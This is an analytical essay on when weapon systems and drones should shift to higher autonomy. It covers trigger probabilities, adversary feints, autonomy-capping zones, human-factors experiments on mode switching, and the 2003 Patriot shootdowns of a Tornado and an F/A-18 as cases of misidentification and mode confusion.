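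The formula has the same form as the one for firing at a single track, but W now covers everything the automatic mode might hit while it is on. D covers only the losses that switching to that mode would prevent. If the operators are keeping up, D is close to zero and the threshold is close to 1.

A radar lock is evidence of an attack, so it raises p, the probability of an attack. An operator can fall behind because of a crowded shipping lane as well as an attack, so his slowness isn't evidence of an attack, but it does raise D, the cost of delay. A weapon that raised its autonomy on workload alone would be reacting to the cost of delay without evidence that there was anything to shoot at, which is a good argument for combining the two triggers.

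Even a very accurate trigger can leave p low, because attacks are rare. Suppose an attack comes in 1 of 10,000 watch periods, and the trigger catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the other periods. In 10,000 periods there will be about one real alarm and ten false ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is

p = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.09

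or about 9 percent. The same trigger does much better when attacks are more common.

| Periods with an attack | Chance that an alarm is real | Switch only if D is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 10 times W |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | about equal to W |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | a tenth of W |

The trigger is therefore a good reason to raise the weapon's autonomy during a series of raids but a poor one during a quiet patrol, even though the software is the same. The system lacks information about how likely an attack is, so someone has to supply it. A captain can do that by arming the trigger when the ship enters dangerous waters and disarming it afterwards.

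A second trigger with the same accuracy would also help. If the weapon switched only when both went off, and their errors were independent, p would rise from 9 to 99 percent. The weapon would miss 2 percent of attacks instead of 1. But two triggers that depend on the same radar can fail together. If the second wrongly confirmed half of the first one's false alarms, p would be only about 16 percent.

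The change of mode can have a cost of its own, because the crew has to work out what the machine is now doing. Giele, Mioch and colleagues, in *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams*, include such coordination costs in their model of when to reallocate work. If each switch costs S, the threshold becomes

p > (W + S) / (W + D)

If D is 11 times W and there is no penalty for switching, the threshold is 8.3 percent, so the 9 percent alarm justifies a switch. A switching penalty of a tenth of W raises the threshold to 9.2 percent, and the weapon should not switch. When the decision is that close, a designer shouldn't leave it to a formula whose inputs are guesses.

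### Why an opponent may try to deceive a trigger

These calculations cover only accidental false alarms, but in war an opponent can also cause them deliberately. A feint that switches a ship to automatic fire may make it waste interceptors, or shoot at a neutral aircraft and cause a diplomatic crisis. Repeated feints may also persuade the crew to turn the trigger off. In the example with one attack in 10,000 periods, a convincing feint in 1 of every 1,000 periods would roughly double the false alarms and cut the chance that an alarm is real from 9 percent to less than 5 percent.

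An attacker may also want to avoid setting off the trigger. He could make the attack look like ordinary traffic for as long as possible, or keep it just below the level at which the system reacts, for example by sending five missiles if the rule requires more than five.

Another weakness of workload triggers is that they can raise a weapon's autonomy when its information is at its worst. A large number of ambiguous tracks overloads the crew, which sets off the trigger, and also makes the software more likely to misidentify something.

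Keeping secret the threshold at which the weapon raises its autonomy helps until the opponent works it out by provoking the weapon and watching how it reacts. Changing the threshold often makes this harder, but also makes the weapon less predictable to its own crew. Restricting what the weapon may do after it switches is probably better protection. If the new mode lets it engage only fast, low, inbound tracks, most successful feints will make it waste ammunition rather than shoot down an airliner.

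### Drones that lose their radio link

An opponent can sometimes trigger a drone to raise its own autonomy by jamming its radio. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, describes how this works in Ukraine. Jamming routinely cuts the link between operator and drone, which helps explain both sides' interest in automatic guidance for the last part of the flight. The operator locks the drone on to a target, and the drone completes the attack after contact is lost. Carey writes that the human contribution often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact.

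In this case the operator has already used his engagement authority. At 30 metres per second, a drone covers the last 300 metres in ten seconds, and its software only has to keep following the same object. The attack can still go wrong if the software switches to a similar vehicle nearby or if a civilian walks up to the target, because the operator can no longer call the drone off. He can't call off many other weapons after firing them either.

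The case is different if the drone loses its link and then looks for a target itself, because the choice of target passes from a person to the machine. US weapons policy makes a similar distinction for semi-autonomous weapons that lose communications. Under the threshold rule, jamming raises the loss from waiting because no operator can act, but it provides no evidence that whatever the drone has found is a legitimate target.

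Some cases fall between the operator choosing the target and the drone choosing it. Suppose the operator chooses a truck, the link fails, the truck disappears behind trees, and the drone finds a truck on the other side. It is very likely the same truck if only two seconds have passed, but after two minutes the drone is in effect choosing a truck itself. Designers could make the operator's choice expire if the drone loses sight of the target for more than a few seconds.

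### Zones that cap autonomy

Carey thinks that approving every engagement can no longer be the main safeguard, because jamming and the number of drones defeat it. He proposes that commanders assess the risk in each cell of a battlefield map in advance and set a limit on autonomy there for a fixed period. Each system would have a certified rating for how well it carries out a given kind of attack. In a cell with no civilians or friendly forces, a suitably rated drone could find and attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and the others would need direct human control.

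A drone would carry a map and a clock, and would change its own mode when it crossed a line on the map or a time window ended. This shift is authorised in advance, requires no radio link, and has a much simpler trigger than workload. Armed forces already use similar boundaries, such as kill boxes and no-fire areas.

The trigger can fail if the drone is wrong about where it is. If satellite navigation is unavailable and the drone's own position estimate drifts by 2 percent of the distance flown, the estimate could be off by 300 metres after 15 kilometres. A village 200 metres beyond the boundary would not be safe. To prevent this, Carey would refuse to certify a drone for autonomous operation in a cell where its position is too uncertain.

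The larger difficulty is that even an accurate position doesn't show who is there. A family may return to a farmhouse an hour after a staff officer marked the cell as empty. Carey criticises the alternative of choosing a drone's program before launch because the commander may be unable to change it when it matters, but a map loaded before launch has the same weakness. The time limit reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. Carey acknowledges that most of the effort is in classifying the cells correctly and updating them as the fighting shifts.

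He also describes a fail-safe that drops the drone to its most restrictive mode when a window expires or the drone crosses a boundary, and keeps it there until someone loads a new designation. Applied strictly, this would let a drone that is out of contact lower its own autonomy but not raise it. That is safer, but it loses much of the military benefit, because a drone that entered a permissive cell while jammed could not use the freedom the commander had granted there.

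Drawing the map could take considerable work. Carey cites Ukraine's drone commander, who says the most dangerous zone extends roughly 25 kilometres on each side of the front. A stretch 25 kilometres deep and 10 kilometres wide contains 1,000 cells if each is 500 metres across. Renewing every cell four times a day, at one minute each, would take 67 hours of work a day, or about three people on duty at all times. A military staff could manage that, and a minute is far longer than an operator has for an incoming missile. Carey expects AI to draft such maps eventually and wants people to keep the final decision. If the drafts are nearly always right, the officers who check them may start to approve cells as automatically as an overloaded operator approves shots.

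## Experiments comparing changes made by the operator with changes made by the system

An automatic trigger for changing the level of autonomy is worth having only if it works better than letting the operator make the change. Researchers have compared the two in simulators, mostly with students flying an aircraft or running a plant. None of the experiments below involved firing a weapon.

### Brain signals and a key

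*Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, 2006) is the most direct comparison. Students did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a set of cross hairs, kept two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four gauges that usually corrected themselves. Only the joystick task could switch between manual and automatic. In the first experiment, a computer switched it according to the student's brain activity, to keep his engagement steady. In the second, the student pressed a key when he wanted help, and the computer took over the joystick task for ten seconds.

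The published abstract reports that workload was lower and memory for instrument readings was better when the system switched by itself. A longer manuscript held by NASA, *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, supports only the workload finding. Each experiment tested 40 students and dropped four who couldn't manage the tasks. Workload was 20 percent lower when the computer did the switching, a large difference of about one standard deviation. Students remembered 68 percent of the readings when the computer switched and 64 percent when they used the key, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published version may have analysed the data differently, so the workload result is safer to rely on.

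Both experiments also had a control group, in which each student got the same schedule of switches as a student in the main group but had no influence over it.

| What decided when the computer took over | Workload score | Error in managing fuel | Readings remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own brain signals | 58.6 | 160 | 68% |
| Another student's brain signals | 63.3 | 146 | 61% |
| The student's own key presses | 73.5 | 183 | 64% |
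| Another student's key presses | 60.5 | 128 | 71% |

The students who pressed the key had a significantly higher workload and managed the fuel significantly worse than the control students, who got identical help without asking for it. But basing the switches on a student's own brain signals did not significantly lower his workload compared with basing them on somebody else's. So the lower workload probably came from not having to choose, and there is little sign that the computer chose good moments. One exception was that students with a complacent attitude to automation remembered fewer readings when the switches followed another person's brain signals.

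This supports Rouse's point that asking for help is one more task. Pressing the key can't have been much of a burden, because most students used the automation only about 7 percent of the time, or roughly six presses in a 15-minute trial. Bailey and colleagues think the extra work came from monitoring one's own performance to judge whether help was needed. They also found that students who pressed more often did worse at the joystick task, and took this as another disadvantage of choosing. But it could just as well mean that students who were struggling asked for more help.

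The ten-second limit made the choice more work than it has to be, since the operator had to decide again each time the help ran out. An Aegis captain who activates a package of doctrine statements decides once, and the package stays active until someone turns it off.

In the same experiments, the self-correcting gauges failed in either 10 or 35 percent of cases, and the students had to catch the failures. In the experiment with the key, they caught 91 percent of failures when failures were common but only 80 percent when they were rare. Operators supervising a weapon would presumably see failures even less often and might catch a smaller share of them.

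### Longer sessions and loud noise

A longer experiment on a simulated industrial plant contradicts the workload result. Thirty-six people trained for three hours and then worked for four, part of that time in loud noise. The automation changed after certain events for one group and when performance slipped for another, while the third group changed it themselves. No arrangement clearly produced the best performance. The people who made their own changes managed the plant more actively and felt more confident. Those whose automation reacted to their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups.

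Practice may explain part of the difference, because choosing a mode presumably takes less effort once a person knows the system well. The triggers also differed, and a system that steps in whenever someone makes a mistake may be more tiring to work with than one that reacts to brain signals, particularly over four hours.

Another experiment with the same kind of plant is relevant to the worry that people under stress will choose too late. Sixty participants controlled the level of automation themselves, with a free, prompted or forced choice. All three reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose more automation when it was noisy. Forced choice had a slight advantage. People under strain can therefore recognise that they need help and take it, at least when the strain lasts for hours, but a missile raid may be over before anyone notices the strain.

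### Losing track of who is doing the task

Machine-initiated changes have a drawback that a workload score doesn't measure. Demaris Montgomery, a psychologist (not the Montgomery who interviewed Aegis operators), measured it for NASA in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (2001). Seventeen students kept two reservoirs within safe limits while they reset gauges and clicked on warning bars. Sometimes the student decided when the computer would take over the gauges. Sometimes the computer took over when the student's performance fell below a threshold, and either the student or the computer decided when to switch back.

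A student who tried to reset a gauge that the computer was already handling made a mode error, meaning he acted as if the system were in a different mode.

| Who switched the gauges | Display updates with gauges automated | Gauge events dealt with | Mode errors per automated update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student, both ways | 19 | 86% | 1.4% |
| The computer to automatic, the student back | 53 | 93% | 6.1% |
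| The computer, both ways | 30 | 87% | 9.4% |

When the computer made all the changes, students were nearly seven times as likely to be wrong about which mode the system was in as when they made the changes themselves. But they missed the fewest gauge events when the computer turned the automation on and left them to turn it off. Part of that gain came from using more automation. The scoring discouraged students from switching it on, because they earned points only for gauges they reset by hand. Students who did all their own switching had the highest scores at first, but not after Montgomery corrected for this.

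A second experiment, with 18 students, added a compromise in which the computer signalled that a change was due and the student made it. If the student ignored the signal, the mode display went from white through blue, green and yellow to red. Students made mode errors about as often under this compromise as when the computer turned the automation on by itself. In the first experiment, mode errors had been more frequent when the computer switched the automation both on and off. Montgomery concluded that involving the operator had probably removed the extra errors. That is plausible, but the second experiment had no group in which the computer switched both ways by itself, so the conclusion depends on comparing different students doing slightly different tasks.

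But under the compromise, students who waited for a signal and then switched dealt with 90 percent of gauge events, compared with 95 percent when the computer switched to automatic without them. Those five percentage points may matter more than a few stray key presses when the task involves a gauge. The stray presses could easily matter more with a weapon, because an operator who is wrong about the mode may let a shot go ahead by mistake.

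### Suggesting a change or imposing it

In his master's thesis at North Carolina State University, *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, Clamann (2003) tested a similar compromise with 40 novices in a simulated air traffic control task. A second task, watching gauges, measured their workload and determined when a change was due. The computer suggested the change in one trial and imposed it in the other. Clamann expected that having to answer suggestions would hurt performance when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, which demand the most thought. He found no sign of this, and during automated periods people did better when the computer had suggested the change.

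That comparison may make the suggestions look somewhat better than they were. People who can decline automation will tend to accept it when it suits them, so the automated periods in the two trials may not have been equally difficult. But one of the main reasons to ask people is to let them choose those convenient moments. The experiment also found that people did better with automation that gathered information than with automation that made decisions, and firing on a target depends on a decision.

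People can come to depend on being prompted. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, describes an experiment in which 20 students drove with a cruise control that could brake only gently. In the first three trials, they had to judge for themselves when the car ahead was braking too hard for the cruise control to handle. In the next seven, an alert correctly told them each time. In the eleventh, the car ahead braked hard but no alert came, and the students reacted significantly late. A crew used to a system that proposes automatic fire might likewise wait for the proposal, which won't come if the software fails to recognise the attack.

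### Whether people need a choice at all

Some evidence suggests that people do better when someone else has already set the level of automation. In the first of two experiments in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) let 36 students choose how much help they got from a computer that was right 90 percent of the time. The students had to pick out lines and tones that were slightly shorter than the rest. In the second experiment the researchers assigned the level, and performance was better. Students with weaker control over their attention wanted more automation, so the choices reflected real differences between people, but choosing didn't improve the results. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues similarly found that operators who could choose how much information a system gave about itself were no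 more accurate than those with a fixed setting.

These results favour neither the operator nor the machine for changing the mode during a task. They fit better with a captain who sets the mode before a watch and leaves it alone unless the situation clearly changes.

Johnson's (2025) review, *Teaming With Technology*, doesn't settle the matter either. It combined experiments from 2000 to 2025 in settings relevant to industry and found that adaptive automation reliably lowers workload and moderately improves performance, but such automation may still be no better than automation the operator turns on himself. The review is more useful on what triggers a change. According to its abstract, people's trust is healthier when the change follows an event or the person's own state, when they can see what has happened, and when they can quickly override it. Problems arise when a change triggered by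 performance is opaque or badly timed. This agrees with the results for the tired and anxious participants in the four-hour experiment.

### The rejected take-off

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, makes the best theoretical case for letting a machine act without consent. Suppose an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. The pilot should stop if the plane is below V1, the speed by which he must have begun braking in order to stop, and continue the take-off if it has reached V1. Pilots who brake at or above V1 sometimes run off the end of the runway.

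Inagaki built a probability model of the decision to continue or abort a takeoff when an engine may have failed, and concluded that airlines should neither automate it fully nor always leave it to the pilot. According to his lecture *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005), the pilot should have authority far below V1. Just below V1, the computer should have authority if the pilot might hesitate because he can't tell whether the engine has really failed. Between these speeds, who should have authority depends on the situation.

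A much simpler calculation than Inagaki's gives the same pattern. Let q be the chance that the pilot hasn't decided by the deadline, e the chance that he decides wrongly if he does decide in time, and c the chance that the computer decides wrongly. If a late decision is as bad as a wrong one, and the computer is never late, the computer does better when

c < q + (1 − q)e

Suppose the computer is wrong 5 percent of the time and an unhurried pilot 2 percent. With plenty of time, the chance q that the pilot decides too late is close to zero, so the pilot is the better choice. The computer becomes better once q exceeds about 3 percent, which is plausible with one second left. If the computer is wrong 20 percent of the time, the pilot is the better choice until q exceeds about 18 percent.

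The argument for the computer therefore holds only if the machine recognises the problem nearly as well as the pilot does, the pilot may hesitate, and the deadline is known. In aviation, the deadline is V1, which the crew works out before the take-off begins. Inagaki's analysis also supports a remedy other than automation, because his model indicated that conventional warnings do little to prevent these accidents and that cockpits need a different kind of display.

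Inagaki argues that a machine may take a life-saving action nobody has just ordered if the operator approved such actions beforehand, which makes it a pre-authorised shift. To reduce surprises, he added level 6.5 to the usual scale of automation. At this level the machine tells the person what it is going to do and does it at once, whereas level 6 gives the person a chance to veto the action and level 7 reports it afterwards.

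One of Inagaki's examples is an airliner that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. When the ground-proximity alarm sounded, the pilot pulled up and applied full thrust but left the speed brakes extended. Hardly anyone would want full thrust and speed brakes together, so Inagaki thinks the aircraft could reasonably have retracted the brakes by itself. That would have completed what the pilot was plainly trying to do. Similarly, a ship's computer that turned on a fire-control radar after the captain ordered a missile launch would be helping to carry out his order. If it switched to automatic fire because the captain seemed busy, it would be acting on a guess about an intention he had not shown.

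### What carries over to weapons

A ship under attack has a rough equivalent of V1, the last moment at which an interceptor can still reach the missile. For a very fast missile, that moment may come before anyone can decide, and if the captain has approved automatic fire for that case, Inagaki's argument applies fairly well. But while V1 depends on the aircraft's own weight and runway, the ship's deadline depends on what the approaching object is and what it will do next, so misidentifying the object also produces a false deadline. An attacker may also try to deceive the ship's system, a problem that a computer monitoring an aircraft's engines doesn't face.

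Designers sometimes leave the action to a person even when time is short. Inagaki notes that the collision-avoidance system on airliners typically warns pilots 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and that pilots are expected to respond within five seconds and carry out the manoeuvre themselves. A ship has about as much time in the earlier example, 32 seconds against a missile at 850 metres per second. The pilot's job is easier, though, because the system specifies whether to climb or descend, and he faces one conflict while a ship may face several missiles.

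The laboratory results apply less well to weapons, mainly because the machine took over different tasks. It moved a joystick in Bailey's experiments and reset gauges in Montgomery's, whereas a weapon that switches to automatic fire takes over judging targets. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning people from active controllers into passive monitors can be a poor design choice, especially when society still holds them responsible for the outcome, as it would a ship's captain.

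De Visser and colleagues ran an experiment closer to military work, in which people supervised several uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles on a simulated reconnaissance mission. The experiment compared manual, fixed and adaptive automation, but did not settle whether the operator or the system should change the level of automation.

The participants and the stakes in the laboratory also differ from those at sea. Students with a few hours of practice probably find choosing a mode harder than a crew that has drilled it for months, which would make system-invoked changes look better in the laboratory than they would be at sea. Danger could slow the crew's choices, which would have the opposite effect. In Montgomery's experiments the worst mistake was penalized 250 points and the system then reset itself, so a design that occasionally led to a terrible mistake could still have had a good average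 score.

Armed forces could run a better test in their own simulators. Warfare officers would face raids that included an airliner or a friendly jet. In some raids the officers would change the mode themselves, in others the system would propose the change, and in others the system would make the change without asking. A control group would receive mode changes timed for another crew, as in Bailey's experiments, to show whether the trigger's timing helped. The researchers would report separately how many missiles got through and how many innocent aircraft were shot down. To detect a rise in wrongful shootdowns from 1 percent of raids to 2 percent, by the usual statistical standards, they would need about 2,300 simulated raids for each arrangement, whereas Bailey's comparison had 18 students in each group.

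## How operators lose track of the mode they are in

In Demaris Montgomery's experiments, some students tried to reset a gauge that the computer was already handling, but this did no harm. An American missile unit in Iraq appears to have made a similar mistake with its launchers in 2003, and a Navy pilot died.

Such mode errors are possible whenever the same input has different effects in different modes. They are more likely if the mode can change without the operator doing anything, or if the display doesn't clearly show which mode is active.

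A simple mix-up between modes may have caused the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 on 20 January 1992. The aircraft was descending towards Strasbourg when it hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Its pilots used the same knob to set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. In one mode "-3.3" meant 3.3 degrees, and in the other "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 150 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees is about 880 feet per minute, so a pilot who dialled in the right digits in the wrong mode would descend nearly four times as fast as he intended. French investigators couldn't be certain why the aircraft descended so steeply, but this mix-up was one of their main explanations. Airbus later changed the display to show the rate in four digits.

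If that explanation is right, the pilots had either chosen the wrong mode or forgotten to change it, and the computer had not switched modes by itself.

### Modes that change by themselves

In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied what happens when the computer can also change the mode. A simple device changes mode only when its user tells it to, so a mode error is usually a wrong action by someone who has forgotten an earlier choice. An airliner's flight computer can also change mode because the aircraft has reached a target altitude or is close to a speed limit, or because the other pilot has entered something. Pilots then have to keep track of changes they didn't make, and their typical error is failing to step in when they should. They discover the change through an automation surprise, when the aircraft does something they didn't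 expect.

On Asiana Airlines flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013, the pilot pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In doing so, he unintentionally put the automatic throttle into a mode that no longer maintained the aircraft's speed, and the crew noticed the loss of speed too late.

In 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published a study of how pilots keep track of modes. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator that included several events designed to make the automation hard to follow. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and what they did, and examined how well they understood the automation. The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than the indicators that show the active modes. They often missed automatic mode changes and often failed to check modes they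 had just selected themselves. Sometimes a pilot looked at the name of a new mode without working out what it meant for the aircraft.

*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites this study as evidence that looking at an indicator doesn't guarantee awareness of what it shows. It adds that people can be aware of information they haven't looked at directly. A recording of a weapon operator glancing at the word "automatic" would therefore not prove that he knew what the weapon would do next. The study's scenario was unusually difficult, so it can't establish how often such errors occur on ordinary flights, but the pilots were experienced and flew that aircraft professionally.

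### Patriot before 2003

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the Patriot air-defence system as having only two engagement modes. Semi-automatic mode is management by consent, and automatic mode is management by exception.

The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and the computer is more likely to misidentify something. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley accepts that defence against ballistic missiles is too fast and complicated for a person to control each step, but he thinks success in that war made the Army complacent.

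The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during a month of the 2003 Iraq war in which Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. It estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units deployed could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If there were five million, and the system mistook an aircraft for a missile once in a million observations, it would still report five false missiles alongside the nine real ones. American Patriot units carried out eleven engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

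### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 17,900 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, heading straight for them. The system sent an electronic friend-or-foe query and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

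The inquiry found several contributory factors. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered models from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The rules of engagement weren't strict enough to protect a friendly aircraft that met those criteria. The Army had trained the crew to fire early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could only reach their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace, and they lacked the codes for one of the two friend-or-foe systems that might have identified the Tornado.

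The other system failed because of a fault in the Tornado, most likely in its power supply. The navigator had checked the switches, and the crew didn't know anything was wrong. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen, too, could be mistaken about the state of their equipment. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a modification so that every kind of failure would trigger the warning.

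US Central Command was less critical of the Patriot crew than of the transponder. It found that the crew had not been negligent and had fired within their rules in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Neither inquiry reported that the crew had mistaken the system's mode. The errors in the Tornado case were wrong identification and too much trust in the computer. But the case led to a new procedure that made a mode error possible eleven days later.

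### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers in standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, the commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before the system engaged it.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference had caused a Patriot radar to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that the batteries should prepare to engage. But they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either didn't know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the place where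 the missile should have been, it began searching with its own seeker, found one of the jets and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The order was harmless in one mode and lethal in the other.

| Engagement mode | Launchers in standby, hostile track | Launchers moved to ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | No launch until an operator approves |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch, unless an operator stops it |

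The middle column is the same for both modes. While the launchers were in standby, a battery held its fire whether it was in automatic or semi-automatic mode, so the director could not tell the mode from the battery's behaviour. He could learn it from a display, a report or memory.

Standby also had two functions, keeping the launchers from being ready and withholding permission to fire. The director wanted only to ready the launchers, but the change also gave permission to fire. In 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes had kept readiness and permission to fire separate for their Phalanx. An Aegis crew that turned the fire-inhibit key with an Auto-Special statement active would get much the same result as the Patriot unit, but the key's only purpose is to make the weapons live, so a sailor is less likely to turn it just to get ready.

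### How automatic the shootdowns were

Accounts of both shootdowns disagree about how much of the decision to fire people made. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew in the Tornado case launched the missile and had time to consider it. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as "largely automatic". Montgomery, who interviewed Aegis operators for her study of trust in weapons, concludes that the Patriot crews could step in but generally let the system act without them.

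The word "autonomous" added to the confusion. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but the British inquiry used the word for a battery operating without its normal links to headquarters. A unit can be autonomous in that sense even if a soldier approves every shot. The inquiry's summary doesn't specify the engagement mode. Its description fits semi-automatic mode somewhat better, although a crew in automatic mode could also have had a minute to stop the missile.

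The accounts of the F/A-18 are harder to reconcile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile, and concluded that the battery itself was under attack. Each report made the other crews more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. In this version people decided to fire, and the jet was the target from the start. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary didn't identify them.

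Hawley calls the order to ready the launchers "tantamount to an order to engage", so investigators may have described the same order as a launch order. But an order for two missiles sounds more deliberate than an order to ready the launchers. The accounts also differ on blame. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted, while Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he didn't stop the missile in flight. Both could be true, since a commander can reject a board's recommendation.

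Hawley's account deserves considerable weight because his team read the inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the case. But he published it nearly fourteen years after the event, in a paper he describes as mostly a personal story. The F/A-18 case was therefore probably a mode error, but this has not been established.

### What the reviews recommended

The Defense Science Board blamed poor friend-or-foe equipment, weak connections between air-defence systems, and a way of operating Patriot that suited heavy missile attacks better than the war in Iraq. The board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's major actions.

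*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators. It reports that earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but this information was never included in training or procedures. Crews practised fixed drills and learned to trust the system without question. The Army's own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Hawley puts most of the responsibility on the people who designed the system, the training and the procedures over many years.

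A crew that approves whatever the computer recommends is in effect operating an automatic weapon, whatever mode is selected. Breaking Defense used the Patriot as an example of the "illusion of human judgment". The official mode may therefore have mattered less than the crew's habits in the Tornado case, but it mattered a great deal in the F/A-18 case if Hawley is right.

After the Tornado shootdown and before the F/A-18 was hit, commanders added a human step to an automatic system. More operator control is a sensible response, but the person who took that step didn't correctly understand the system's mode.

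### Modes that people choose and modes that machines choose

According to Hawley, the Patriot never changed its own mode. People had left the batteries in automatic mode and put the launchers in standby. A rule that only people may change the mode would have made no difference, nor would it have helped the pilots in the 2007 study who failed to check their own selections. Losing track of the mode is often a worse problem in a military unit than in a cockpit, because one person may choose the mode and another, at a different headquarters, may give an order that depends on it.

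An operator can also lose track of the mode when the system changes it without a command. Suppose, using invented rates, that he loses track of one in fifty of his own changes and one in ten of the machine's. After five changes of his own, the chance that he has lost track of at least one is nearly 10 percent. One further change by the machine raises it to about 19 percent. The direction of this effect agrees with Demaris Montgomery's results.

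An operator who changes the mode by hand knows about the change at least at that moment, but if the system changes it, an overloaded operator may never notice.

One advantage of machines is that they can be built to notify everyone who needs to know about every change. An officer who switches a battery to automatic during an attack may forget to tell headquarters. A well-designed system-invoked shift could therefore leave the rest of the unit better informed than a manual one, but only if its alerts get people's attention.

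### Announcing the change

In the simulator study *Good Vibrations* (1999), Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter signalled unexpected changes in a cockpit system's mode with a visual cue, a vibration on the skin, or both. People detected more of the changes and reacted faster when there was a vibration, and the vibration didn't interfere with the visual tasks they were doing at the same time. This is good evidence that a signal outside the crowded visual display can help, although a crew under fire already has to deal with noise, movement and other alarms.

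Announcing a mode change helps mainly at the moment of the change. The tactical director had trouble with a mode that someone had set earlier, and a vibration when the battery first went to automatic would not have helped him if he wasn't there to feel it. He needed a reminder of the mode when he was about to give the order.

### Showing what will happen next

A display can provide that reminder by describing the system's next action instead of naming its mode. In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (1998), Michael Feary and colleagues at NASA tried this with airline pilots in a simulator. One group received training in how the autopilot controls climbs and descents. Another received the same training plus a new display that described what the aircraft was doing rather than which control mode was active. Training alone improved performance, and adding the display improved it more.

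For the Patriot, such a display might warn that three batteries will fire at a particular track as soon as their launchers are ready. The director would not have to remember the engagement mode and launcher status and work out how they combine. The warning would have to appear where he gives his orders, and it would be accurate only if his headquarters had up-to-date information from every battery.

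### Fewer modes, or fewer combinations

Removing modes may not be enough to keep operators from losing track. The Patriot had only two, and the trouble came from combining them with the launcher setting. Each two-position control added to a system doubles the number of possible combinations, so five such controls give 32, even if the manual lists only two modes.

Having too few modes also causes problems. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode for being nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. Commanders used standby to create an intermediate setting that the designers hadn't provided. Removing modes that crews need may lead them to improvise others.

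The Army later added a way to prevent automatic firing while keeping the launchers ready. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, describes this setting, called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement. Standby, by contrast, prevented automatic firing by taking the launchers out of readiness. If Weapon Safe had existed and been switched on in April 2003, an order to ready the launchers should not have allowed them to fire automatically.

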